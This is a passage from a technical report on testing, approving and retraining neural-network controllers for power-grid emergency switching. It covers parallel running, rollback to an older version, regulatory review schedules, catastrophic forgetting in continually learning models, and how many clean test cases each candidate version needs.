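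The new version would then run in parallel, receiving live measurements and recording its choices while the old version stayed in control. This is a good way to find a miswired input or readings that the simulator never produced, but it provides little evidence about rare events. The chance of seeing even one line failure in three months is only about 22%. If the new version proposes no false trips in that time, the owner can be 95% confident only that it would make fewer than about 12 a year. Two weeks might be enough to find the problems that parallel running can reveal, and the simulated tests would have to cover the rest.

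Parallel running also cannot show how a new version of a topology controller handles the results of its own switching, because the old version is still rearranging the grid. Engineers can compare the two versions' individual choices, but they need a simulation to see the effect of a day of the new version's choices.

The plan also needs a rollback procedure. The old version should stay installed so that operators can return to it at once if the new one performs badly. Returning to it is safe only if the grid is still the one it was approved for. If the owner retrained the network because of line C, going back would restore a network that was not trained for a third line. In that case, control should go to the conventional scheme after an engineer has updated its table.

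NERC would probably not have to rewrite the standard to allow this. R2 lets the owner and the reliability coordinator agree on a different review schedule, so they could set the tests in advance and agree that the coordinator will respond within a week when a planned version passes. Each version would still get its own written approval. With two weeks of parallel running and a week for the response, an owner could retrain about once a month.

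### Controllers that learn in service

Some controllers could adjust their weights continuously while they run. They might adapt to line C within days, but nobody would have tested the version in control at any given moment. EASA's 2024 concept paper rules out such models in aviation. The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, even continuous ones, and suggests that makers limit how far the updates can go.

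The main technical danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. *ProDER* (2025), which covers fault prediction in changing grids, describes the usual defences. One is to mix some old cases into the new training data. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) does this for a power-flow model, choosing the old cases at random. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. But in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, the versions that forgot more made smaller prediction errors, because the old relationships no longer held.

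An emergency controller is especially prone to forgetting. The plant's network makes a decision every second but may have to respond to only one line failure a year. If it learns from that experience, nearly all of its training data comes from hours when the right action is to do nothing. Mixing in old cases helps only if the owner includes plenty of simulated line failures that reflect the current grid.

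A better arrangement is to let one copy learn while a frozen copy controls the plant. At intervals, the owner would freeze the learning copy and test it as a candidate to take over. Computing time is not the obstacle, even at one candidate an hour. A network that fails in one case in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 cases, so with 8,760 candidates a year, hundreds of bad ones could get through. To keep the chance of accepting any at all below 5% for the whole year, each candidate would need

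n ≈ ln(8,760 / 0.05) / 0.0001 ≈ 121,000

clean cases, all newly drawn. That is only about four times as many, and at 12 milliseconds each they would take 24 minutes.

The owner could not have engineers study the new failures or check the simulator against real events every hour. An error in the simulator would affect all 8,760 tests in the same way. Monthly candidates would leave time for both tasks, and when the grid changes suddenly, the conventional scheme can take over until the next candidate is ready.
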